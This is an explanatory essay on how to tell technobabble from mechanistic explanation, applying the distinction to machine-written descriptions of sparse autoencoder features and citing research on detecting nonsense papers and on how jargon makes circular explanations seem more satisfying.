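# Telling technobabble from real mechanism, and testing machine-written explanations of AI models

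## Technobabble and machine-written descriptions of model parts

Technobabble is language that sounds scientific or technical but has no definite meaning from which anyone could predict anything. A mechanistic explanation names the parts of a thing and what each part does, so a reader can work out what will happen when a part changes or goes missing. Here are two explanations, both invented, of how an electric kettle switches itself off:

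- The kettle's thermoreactive matrix harmonises the phase-coupled energy flux until the system attains quantum equilibrium.
- Steam bends a metal strip, which pushes the switch open; take out the strip and the kettle goes on boiling.

Even a reader who believes everything said about the matrix cannot tell what would happen if it came loose. The sentence about the strip uses no technical words, and anyone with a screwdriver can check whether it is wrong.

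A reader could tell the sentences in this pair apart by either style or content. But style does not always indicate content, and this has recently become a practical problem because language models now write very large numbers of fluent explanations of the parts of other language models.

### The word and its uses

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *technobabble* to 1981. Popular histories trace the word to talk about the television series Star Trek, but the dictionary's etymology lists only *techno-* and *babble*, so the link is best treated as likely but not certain.

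Most people know technobabble from Star Trek. io9's *Why Charles Stross Hates Scifi Television's Technogibberish* reports a speech by Ron Moore, who wrote for Star Trek: The Next Generation. Moore said the writers typed "tech" wherever a technical term should go ("the tech is overteching"), and science consultants filled the gaps afterwards. "It's a rhythm and it's a structure, and the words are meaningless," he said. Giant Freakin Robot's *Star Trek Producer Reveals How Little The Writers Care About Science* quotes Brannon Braga, a producer on the franchise, as saying that "a quantum fissure" or "a quantum sinkhole" would have done as well as "quantum singularity".

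Chernikova (2025), in *Science Fiction 'Technobabble'*, studied 100 technobabble terms from films and series and found that they make an invented world believable while sparing the author from explaining how anything in it could happen. They do this by copying the form of real scientific terms. Since they aren't meant to explain, it would be unfair to judge them as bad explanations. Some even acquire a meaning inside the story. Viewers know that a ship with a broken warp drive cannot outrun light, so they can use the term "warp drive" to predict what a ship can do, even though it gives no account of how the drive works.

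Jargon is the specialised vocabulary of a field and may be exact to the people who use it, whereas technobabble in the strict sense has no meaning even for an insider to find. An engineer might write that a bimetallic disc in the kettle's steam path snaps over at its trip temperature and opens a contact in series with the element. Most readers would find that harder to follow than the sentence about the strip, but it supports the same predictions and a few more, such as that the kettle will switch off late if the steam path is blocked. Everyday usage blurs the distinction. The reference entry *Technobabble* defines the word as the use or overuse of technical jargon. It cites John A. Barry, whose 1991 book on the subject allows that technobabble "connotes meaningless chatter about technology" and is also how people in the computer industry communicate. Barry's joke example, a "paper-based,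 productized module", is pompous, but it isn't technobabble in the strict sense because an insider can work out that it means a book.

### What there is to describe inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at one layer and one token position are called an activation. A neuron is a single unit within a layer and contributes one number, which may be high on some tokens and near zero on most.

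Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. The same neuron may respond to cooking verbs, dates and scraps of computer code, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The likely reason, given in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), is that a model represents more features than it has directions. It therefore has to overlap them, spreading each feature across many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many patterns. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few patterns are in use at a time, but it makes individual neurons much harder to interpret.

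Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. In the standard form, which Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, also use, it takes an activation x and computes

h = σ(Wx + b), then x̂ = Vh + c,

where h is a much longer list than x, σ is a simple function that typically sets negative numbers to zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the quantity

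‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large entries in h and so pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how much weight sparsity gets against accuracy.

Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction, the pattern of numbers it adds back into the activation when it is on. W and b determine when the feature switches on. Features tend to respond to one kind of thing more consistently than neurons do, and there are many of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer of Google's model Gemma 2 9B. On average, only 30 to 66 of those features, depending on the layer, were non-zero at any one token.

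Training produces the features without names. One is identified only as number 3031 in layer 5, and a person or a machine has to work out what it is for.

### Why machines write the descriptions, and what they look like

People used to describe neurons by hand, reading the texts on which a neuron was active until they saw a pattern. At five minutes a feature, a million features would take one person about forty working years. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. A year later, Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million SAE features would cost about $200.

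Their procedure is typical. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they then took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and asked a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, to summarise the pattern briefly. The model that writes the description is called the explainer. For one feature, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described the pattern as words for "directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Newer methods don't use passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a model to put a feature's direction into words directly. They object that descriptions inferred from outside behaviour are superficial and that collecting the evidence at scale takes a lot of resources. Natural-language autoencoders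 turn a whole activation, rather than a single feature, into text.

To show what ordinary output looks like, Paulo and colleagues took a sentence in which a man talks about a woman's opportunity at a well-equipped centre, and printed the descriptions of randomly chosen features that were active on it. They did not pick the features for the quality of their descriptions. Three of them begin as follows:

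- "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" (layer 5)
- "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue" (layer 5)
- "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" (layer 0)

All three descriptions read like a careful linguist's notes. A reader can use the description of feminine pronouns to predict that the feature will be active on "she" but not on "table". The description of nouns covers nearly every noun in English, and the phrase "varied applications and contexts" broadens it further. Paulo and colleagues checked each description by having another model use it to pick out the passages on which the feature was active, a task where guessing gets about half right. The model was right 95% of the time with the description of feminine pronouns and 68% with the description of nouns. On a stricter task, judging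 whether the marked words in a passage were the right ones, it scored only 56% with the description of nouns, which suggests that the description contains some information but much less than it seems to.

### The worry

An explainer returns a description for every feature, and the description is just as grammatical when the explainer has found no pattern. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to output an interpretation even for a feature that has no simple one, and they rely on a poor score to expose it. The explainer is somewhat like the specialists who filled in the blanks in Star Trek scripts, although it has 40 real passages to work from and the show's consultants had only the plot.

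OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored poorly. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. GPT-4 is an old model, and neurons are harder to describe than features, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a description written today is wrong.

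Nearly all of these descriptions cover when a component is active but not what it does, and better explainers would not fix this. OpenAI's own example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might keep a count of sentences, and "active on full stops" is true in both cases. Liu and Deng argue that, for SAE features generally, even an accurate description of this kind cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when someone switches the feature on or off. They call the approach correlational rather than mechanistic. Similarly, knowing that the kettle's metal strip is bent whenever the water boils is useful for finding the strip, but it doesn't establish whether the strip switches off the kettle or merely gets hot.

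Such descriptions are still not technobabble, because a statement of when a component is active is a prediction that can be wrong. But a description may explain when a feature switches on without explaining anything that happens afterward, and a reader who takes it for an account of mechanism will overestimate how much they have learned.

How much this matters depends on what the descriptions are for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing every feature in a model, each with an explanation that people can understand, and so guaranteeing that the model will not deceive or do other dangerous things. The list could not provide that guarantee if some of its explanations were empty. Dugan and colleagues have a more modest aim. They build a detector of AI-written text from described features, so that someone auditing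 a decision about a student's essay or a peer review can read which features counted towards it. They discard any feature whose description predicts its activity too poorly, which is sensible because a description that would fit any essay does not help a student contest an accusation.

A careful reader cannot always spot an empty description from its wording. In each of two examples from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described the same feature twice, using different samples of passages. In the first, a description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity gave 54% accuracy in picking out the right passages, while one about food, leftovers and eating gave 89%. Most readers would probably have chosen the food description. In the second, a tidy definition of a buffer as something that shields one thing from another gave 74%, while an untidy list that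 put buffer zones together with "buff" and Buffy, of the television series, gave 93%. A reader who judged by the quality of the prose would have chosen the worse description. Paulo and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate how sampling can go wrong, so the examples show that wording can mislead, but not how often it does.

If we can't judge a description by its wording, we can probably judge it as in the kettle example, by what it lets someone predict about the component that they could not have predicted without it. This includes predicting what happens when the component is removed.

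## The vocabulary of technobabble and of real science

Anyone can read a description in seconds, but finding out what it predicts takes time and computing power, so even a rough hint of content from the wording would be useful. Technobabble has a recognisable vocabulary, and two recent studies have counted its parts, but scientists build their own words in much the same way.

### How writers build technobabble

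Most of the terms in Chernikova's sample (68.5%) have two parts, such as "subspace field" and "time circuit", and only 6.7% have four or more, such as "sleep-inducing alpha rhythm generator". Chernikova attributes the preference for pairs to a need for complexity. One word of a pair normally narrows the other, as in "kettle switch", so "time circuit" suggests that there are several kinds of circuit to distinguish. Minnaard (2025), in *Medical neologism translation and cognitive estrangement in Star Trek subtitles*, collected 152 medical coinages from 17 episodes of Star Trek: The Next Generation. Of these, 119 were new words or phrases, and two thirds of those involved compounding ("neural callipers", "plasma plague").

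Many of the parts used to build technobabble words are Greek or Latin. Chernikova lists prefixes such as hyper-, trans- and intra-, and endings such as -tronic, -ator and -metric, which screenwriters use to form words like "hyperdrive" and "emanator". Minnaard found 11 invented drug names, among them "cordrazine" and "leporazine", that contain no word a viewer could look up but sound like real medicines because of their endings.

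Once a word sounds right, writers use it again. "Flux" is the stock example: Chernikova records "temporal flux", "flux dispersion" and "gravimetric flux density".

Writers also borrow real terms. In 33 of Minnaard's 152 cases, they give an existing term a new meaning. A microtome is a laboratory tool that cuts material into very thin slices for the microscope, but a Star Trek surgeon uses one to sever a brain stem with a beam. Chernikova's list of technobabble includes "gigawatt", an ordinary unit of power equal to a billion watts. Writers can also combine real words into something impossible. "Reverse the polarity of the neutron flow" contains no invented words, but neutrons have no electric charge, so a flow of them has no polarity to reverse.

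Long words and long sentences are a slightly different matter. Chernikova describes a pseudo-scientific style of prose in which "prevail" becomes "occupy a dominant position" and "regulate" becomes "perform regulatory functions". She thinks people write this way partly to hide their meaning, which is not the purpose of technobabble in science fiction. But fiction does make fun of the habit. In one of her examples, from Doctor Who, a character promises to use "trans-temporal extrapolation methods" to neutralise a "residual electronic pattern" on a video. When asked what that means, he says he is going to tape over it. His jargon had a meaning, and a listener who knew it could have predicted what would happen to the tape.

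### The turbo-encabulator

Most technobabble has no such translation. The best-known example, *The Development of the Turbo-Encabulator* (Quick, 1944), is older than the word "technobabble". It was written for a British journal for engineering students and describes an imaginary machine with a "malleable logarithmic casing", a "pentametric fan" and six "hydrocoptic marzelvanes", which are fitted to their shaft to prevent "side fumbling". Time's *For Nofer Trunnions* (1946) reported that American engineers were "avidly reading" a reprint.

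Quick copied the grammar of a real account of a mechanism as well as the vocabulary. The text names parts, gives each a job, and reports failures and the repairs that cured them. It also includes a formula, in which one quantity is "Cholmondeley's annular grillage coefficient" and another comes from readings on a "matapolar refractive pilfrometer", for which Quick refers the reader to a German journal. But whoever looks up one of these words finds only more of them. When a reader wrote to Time to ask what a dingle arm was, the editors answered that it was an adjunct to the turbo-encabulator, for use whenever a "barescent skor motion" is required, which repeats Quick's text without explaining the term.

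One clause in the piece is sound physics. Quick contrasts the new machine with those that generate power by "the relative motion of conductors and fluxes", which is how ordinary generators work. The same sentence then attributes the turbo-encabulator's power to "the modial interaction of magneto-reluctance and capacitive directance". The two halves share a style, so only a reader who already knows some electrical engineering can tell where the physics ends and the nonsense begins.

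### What ties a real term down

Real scientific words are built the same way. "Photography", coined in the 1830s, joins the Greek for "light" and "writing", and "television" mixes Greek with Latin. In chemistry, a name can also describe a molecule's structure, as 2,4,6-trinitrotoluene does. Toluene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a small group attached to one of them. The ring is numbered from that atom, and "2,4,6-trinitro" means that there is a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) at positions 2, 4 and 6. A chemist who has never seen the substance can draw its molecule from the name and calculate what a given number of molecules will weigh. Quick's "tetryliodohexamine" also combines pieces of real chemical names, but it doesn't specify which atoms join to which.

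A scientific term differs from technobabble in having a definition, a measurement or a procedure that fixes how people use it. In electrical engineering, magnetic flux is the amount of magnetic field passing through a loop, measured in webers. If the flux through a single loop of wire changes by one weber per second, a voltmeter across the ends of the wire will read one volt. "Temporal flux" has no unit, and no instrument measures it. Minnaard gives a similar pair from medicine. "Vital signs" are measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure, which one nurse can take and another can check. A starship detects faint and fading "life signs" from orbit, but nobody on board explains how faintness is measured.

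Whether a word has this tie depends on how the writer uses it. "Flux" has an exact meaning in a textbook on generators but none in the sentence about the kettle's "phase-coupled energy flux". A word's roots don't supply the meaning either. Knowing that "photography" comes from the Greek for "light-writing" would not tell anyone how to develop a film. A reader from outside the field generally can't tell from the page whether a word has a definition behind it.

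### Three texts compared

The whole list of traits can be applied to three real examples. The first is a proposal, from Chernikova's Star Trek material, for "extracting the iconometric elements, and triaxilating a recursion matrix". The second comes from *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024), a paper on software that finds garbled terms in published research: "cosine similarity and distance metrics were computed between the tokens of tortured phrases". The third is the machine-written description of a feature that Paulo and colleagues printed: "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts".

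| Trait | Star Trek line | Martel and colleagues | Description of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex words for simple ones | "extracting" | "computed", "metrics" | none |
| Wordiness | little | little | thirteen words for "nouns" |
| Two-word terms | "recursion matrix" | "cosine similarity", "distance metrics" | "proper nouns", "common nouns" |
| Greek or Latin coinages | "iconometric", "triaxilating" | "cosine" | none |
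| Stock words | "matrix" | none | none |
| Terms from another field | "recursion" | "cosine", from trigonometry | none |
| Definite meaning | none | a calculation anyone can repeat | yes, but a very broad one |

On most rows the real sentence looks more like the Star Trek line than like the description. What sets it apart is on the bottom row, and no one could fill in that row by looking at the words. Cosine similarity is a calculation on two lists of numbers, a and b, which here stand for two words:

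cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Martel and colleagues took their lists from a model that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. They expected the words of an established term such as "big data" to be closer to each other than the words of a garbled one. The results could have contradicted this, but the averages were 0.29 for established terms and 0.14 for garbled ones.

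The description of the feature is the plainest of the three. It shows one trait of bad technical prose, wordiness, because proper nouns and common nouns together are just nouns. The description does have a meaning, but it helped a reader only modestly.

### Jargon and emptiness are separate

An explanation can be full of jargon or plain, and it can be predictive or empty, which makes four combinations. Suppose a feature is active on the word "your" when it begins a sentence and on nothing else. Here are four descriptions of it, all invented:

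| | Predictive | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Full of jargon | "Sentence-initial second-person possessive determiners" | "Tokens mediating high-order semantic-pragmatic integration" |
| Plain | "The word 'your' at the start of a sentence" | "Fires on important words" |

In the text "Your train leaves at nine. Keep your ticket.", a reader using either of the predictive descriptions will pick the first word and not the second "your", though one of the descriptions requires checking a grammar book first. The description about semantic-pragmatic integration doesn't identify any word, and most people would at least be suspicious of it.

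"Fires on important words" is the description to worry about, even though it is short, clear and free of jargon. Hardly any result would count against it. Someone could argue that "train", "nine" or "ticket" is important, and if the feature turned out to be active on "your", they could argue that "your" is important too, because it tells the passenger whose train it is.

"Fires on important words" would probably beat guessing for a good many features, since few people would pick "at" as an important word. But the description would suit thousands of other features equally well, so it tells the reader nothing about this one in particular. A comparison with guessing is therefore not enough. A test of style cannot catch the problem either, because counting jargon would pass "Fires on important words" and flag the description about possessive determiners.

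### Telling nonsense from science by its wording

Of the three bodies of evidence on how well wording works as a test, the purest comes from a game that uses only titles, which contain almost no argument. The physicist David Simmons-Duffin wrote snarXiv, a program that generates fake physics papers at random from fashionable terms. (The name plays on arXiv, where physicists post papers before publication.) Players see one real title and one fake and pick the real one. In the first six months they made more than 750,000 guesses and got 59% right, where chance would give 50%. The game repeated the most confusing real titles more often, which probably lowered the figure a little.

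The mistakes are more informative than the average. Only 41 of 153 guesses were right for "Heterotic on Half-flat", a real paper from 2004. Players also did worse than chance on real titles containing "Saturn", "secret" or "enough", apparently because ordinary words did not sound like physics. So they were judging by style, which misled them on these titles. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons (2016) did far better, scoring 18 out of 20, and noticed that too many buzzwords gave some fakes away. Twenty questions is a small sample, but expertise may well help here, partly because a physicist can judge from the terms' meanings which ones can sensibly go together.

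Computers have had more success with whole papers. The program SCIgen became famous in 2005 when a conference accepted one of its papers. It drops random keywords into ready-made sentence frames, according to *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010), and its output passes for human work until someone competent tries to understand it. The survey *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) reports that a detector by Amancio, which turns each text into a network, was right at least 89% of the time. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) built a detector with a precision of 83.6%, meaning about five in six of the papers it flagged were SCIgen's. They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and quietly removed 34, and the other 197 were still available, some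 for sale.

The detectors behind these figures identify the output of a particular program more than they identify nonsense in general. Labbé told Nature in 2014 that SCIgen papers are "quite easy to spot", and his method was to search for the program's characteristic vocabulary. This works very well on SCIgen papers but offers no protection against nonsense from other sources, so the figures are weaker support for judging by style than they appear.

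A cue that separates two equal-sized groups quite well can be useless for finding a rare item in a large collection. Cabanac and Labbé estimate that SCIgen generated 75 of every million papers in computing. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of real papers and 89% of fakes. Out of a million papers, it would flag about 67 of the 75 fakes and about 110,000 real ones, so only about one in 1,650 flagged papers would be fake.

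"Tortured phrases", the third body of evidence, are nonsense produced by removing meaningful jargon, the reverse of the usual picture of technobabble. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) reports published papers that had "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence", and "flag to clamor" instead of "signal to noise". The likely source is paraphrasing software, which some writers use to disguise copied text. The software swaps words for synonyms one at a time, which destroys any term whose meaning is not the sum of its words. For example, "random forest", a statistical method that combines the answers of many decision trees, becomes "arbitrary timberland", which describes only a wood.

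Cabanac and colleagues collected such phrases by hand, at first by chance, and then searched the literature for 30 of them. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that the list has since grown to more than 7,000 expressions, and that a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener, searches about 130 million articles for them. By October 2023 the screener had flagged 11,945 papers. A person has to check each result, because even an exact match can mislead. Writers sometimes do mean "enormous information", and *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many tortured phrases as examples that the screener will probably flag it too.

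A list can only find phrases that somebody has already noticed. To find new ones, Martel and colleagues hid the words of a text one at a time and used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to estimate how likely each hidden word was. If a word was too unlikely, they flagged the whole noun phrase around it. The method caught 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of its flags were correct. It flagged "brain tumor", a legitimate term, and missed "convoluted neural system", the software's version of "convolutional neural network". The earlier method, cosine similarity, was worse at classifying individual phrases. Tortured and legitimate phrases had different average scores, but their individual scores overlapped too much to tell them apart. Martel and colleagues conclude that experts still have to check the results by hand.

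SCIgen and the paraphrasing tools produced bad prose that detectors could find, but current language models write well. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer-review reports and found that the use of language models has reversed the old relationship between complex writing and paper quality. An editor who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign may now do worse than one who ignores it. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv and is one of Kusumegi's co-authors, told Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, that an empty paper's abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable, and that the fault appears only when the reader tries "to follow the logic".

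A description can therefore be empty without jargon, as "fires on important words" is, while the sentence about cosine similarity is heavy with jargon and has an exact meaning. Style is a weak signal of emptiness, and becomes a strong one only when the reader knows which bad writer to look for. It is probably weaker still for machine-written descriptions of features, because one explainer usually writes the whole batch and the style varies little.

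## Why technical words make weak explanations satisfying

Players of the snarXiv game were on guard because they knew that one of the two titles was fake. People reading an explanation in a newspaper or technical report usually aren't, and technical words can then make the explanation feel better than it is. Psychologists have studied this since at least 2008, with results that seemed to conflict. People found explanations with jargon more satisfying in some experiments and harder to follow in others. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to work out when and why each happens.

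### Circular, minimal and complete explanations

Some hard candy gives off light when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo's circular explanation of this was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which only repeats what it is meant to explain. Their complete explanation was that crushing the sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and the energy is absorbed and then released as visible light. A minimal explanation gave only part of a mechanism. The one for a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer included "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell growth, but left out what the changes were.

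They put jargon into these texts in two ways. For added jargon, they kept the plain words and inserted technical ones, so that candy is crushed "and charged leptons collide", and the light comes out "in the form of electromagnetic waves". For replacement jargon, they substituted technical words for plain ones and kept the length the same: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". The terms are real, since electrons are charged leptons and visible light consists of electromagnetic waves, but neither does much to explain why crushing candy produces light.

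The first of three experiments used circular explanations, the second minimal ones and the third complete ones, each with a little over 730 people. Every participant read one plain text, one with jargon added and one with jargon replacing plain words, each about a different phenomenon, and rated them from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of the plain text and how much jargon changed that rating. Asterisks mark changes too small to distinguish from zero.

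| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, plain text | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| with added jargon | +0.68 | −0.02* | −0.08* |
| with replacement jargon | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, plain text | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| with added jargon | −0.10* | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| with replacement jargon | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction with them by about two thirds of a point (b = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.84). Adding it to minimal or complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing their plain words with jargon made them less so. Neither change made any of the explanations easier to understand. When jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation, people found it harder to understand but more satisfying.

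A circular explanation with added jargon still scored lower (about 3.5) than a plain minimal explanation (3.9). This suggests that jargon narrows the difference between a poor explanation and a better one, but that readers without training can tell them apart. The comparison is rough because different people gave the two ratings.

### The gap that jargon seems to fill

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that laypeople notice when a circular explanation leaves out a step, but assume that a technical term in its place supplies what is missing. One of their circular texts said that burning candles leads to cancer by changing "base excision repair", a process by which cells mend their DNA. A reader who has never heard of base excision repair can still assume that it connects candles to cancer. A complete explanation has no missing step, so technical terms only make it harder to follow.

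To test this, they asked 1,014 people to rate how satisfying each explanation was and how much it seemed to have gaps. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and barely changed it for complete ones (−0.04). It also lowered the gap ratings of circular explanations, and those of complete ones to a lesser degree. They then ran a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that runs through another measurement from the part that does not. For circular explanations, 0.48 of a point ran through the gap ratings and 0.37 did not. Jargon also made the writer sound more like an expert, which could itself please people. But it did this for complete explanations too, so it cannot easily explain why satisfaction rose only for the circular ones.

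The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than it may look, because participants rated gaps and satisfaction on the same page, and someone who liked an explanation may have rated it favorably on both. The result can also be read more charitably, since "base excision repair" does narrow down what the candle might be doing, and a participant who remembered some biology could have learned something from it.

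Technical words make circular explanations more satisfying even when the words are invented, so the effect can't depend on what real terms mean. With 509 new participants, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of the real terms, so that food waste in landfills underwent "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. They searched for the new words online to check that they meant nothing. Participants again found circular explanations with these words more satisfying than plain ones and thought they had fewer gaps. This time, the gap ratings accounted for the whole effect. A further experiment with 1,012 people had the same result. It presented the explanations as social media posts and replaced "base excision repair" with "bensatonicity", because the word "repair" might have hinted at what the process does.

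The invented words, which are technobabble in the strict sense, raised satisfaction by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a point, compared with 0.8 for the real ones. Readers may have got a little information from the real terms, or some may have suspected the fakes. Still, a good part of the increase didn't depend on the words meaning anything.

### Asking the reader to do something with it

Two exercises weakened the effect. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a question about it, and rated it again. For the candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, which only the complete explanation covers. Jargon raised the rating of a circular explanation by about 0.95 of a point before the question and about 0.55 afterwards. This supports Cruz and Lombrozo's account better than the mediation analysis does, because here they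 intervened and measured the change in ratings.

In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations and then wrote their own. Their satisfaction with the jargon-laden originals fell by 0.42 points and rose slightly for the plain ones, so the advantage of jargon shrank from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. In both experiments, about half of that advantage remained, even among people who had just tried to use the explanation and had presumably struggled.

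The participants had also predicted how good other people would find their explanations, and they expected to do better on the topics where they had read jargon. Yet only 22.3% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. When 421 new people who had not seen the original texts rated the explanations, those with jargon scored 0.92 higher than those written after plain texts. Explanations written after reading jargon but without using it scored about the same as those written after plain texts. Before writing, the predictions of people who then left out the jargon had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06). After writing, the correlation rose to 0.16, which is still weak. This finding came from a later, exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected jargon to make people overrate their explanations, but people underrated them in every condition.

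### Brain scans and names

The best-known earlier work is *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), in which people read good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant remark was that brain scans trace the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe. Novices and neuroscience students found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, especially the circular ones, but neuroscience experts did not.

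Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked people to choose between a good explanation and a circular one, or call them equal. People chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and only 51.7% when just the circular one did. They also rated longer explanations higher, but length did not account for the appeal of neuroscience.

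In their last experiment, explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" got no higher ratings than explanations that just mentioned "brain scans". Readers liked the mention of the brain, whether or not the wording was technical. Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments cannot separate the effect of an odd word from the effect of alluding to a hidden process, because "bensatonicity" is an odd word that also seems to name such a process. The allusion may be enough by itself, even in everyday language.

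Neuroscience makes explanations modestly more appealing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But when 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class, they liked the good explanation better without the brain scans than with them.

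Väth and colleagues also found no sign that adding neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones, and Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that it raised ratings of both. If readers used technical material only to fill gaps, it should have raised ratings of the good explanations much less. So gap-filling probably doesn't explain the whole effect, and neuroscience may have some prestige of its own.

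Names work in a similar way. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) described people who behaved oddly and explained the behaviour by their tendency to behave that way. The explanation was more persuasive when the tendency had a name. It also helps if other people use the name. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found that American partisans rated a circular explanation as more informative when they thought its label was established in some political community. Participants who read about "dryholysis" presumably thought chemists used the word.

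Meanwhile, research on science communication was finding that jargon does harm. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that those studies mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible the result was. The studies in which jargon helped had added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they appear in different places in the table above.

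### Judging a description by how plausible it seems

Reading machine-written descriptions and keeping the ones that sound right cannot show that they are informative. A reader of the earlier empty example, "Tokens mediating high-order semantic-pragmatic integration", may well assume that linguists know what "semantic-pragmatic integration" is, and so feel that the description has content. Readers felt much the same about "bensatonicity", a meaningless word.

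Cruz and Lombrozo do not think their participants were irrational. A layperson who accepts "base excision repair" without understanding it is relying on biologists, who could explain it. This defence is much weaker for a description of an AI model's feature, because the explainer may have based the phrase on a few dozen passages, and nobody may know what it stands for.

The readers of such descriptions are often researchers, and the evidence is mixed on whether their training protects them. The experts in the 2008 study were not fooled, but Chan and Sloman report that mental health professionals, like laypeople, prefer circular explanations that use an established diagnostic label. In Väth and colleagues' study, some experts with years in academia rated mere restatements highly. A researcher who knows language models well may also know nothing about the subject of a particular feature, such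 as organic chemistry or Finnish grammar.

Requiring plain words in all descriptions would not solve the problem. Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier findings that explanations without jargon make readers more confident in their own understanding, whereas jargon makes them more inclined to ask an expert. A plain description such as "fires on important words" would benefit from that confidence. A better safeguard is to test a description with a question it should be able to answer, as Cruz and Lombrozo tested their participants. Another possible check is to swap its technical terms for invented ones.

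Using a language model as the reader introduces slightly different biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested jargon separately from other features of style. They had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions in technical language, then rewrite those versions back into plain language, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Their illustration of the change turns a remark that exercise helps with blood pressure into "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models, which score answers and are used to train other models towards what people like, preferred the technical version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

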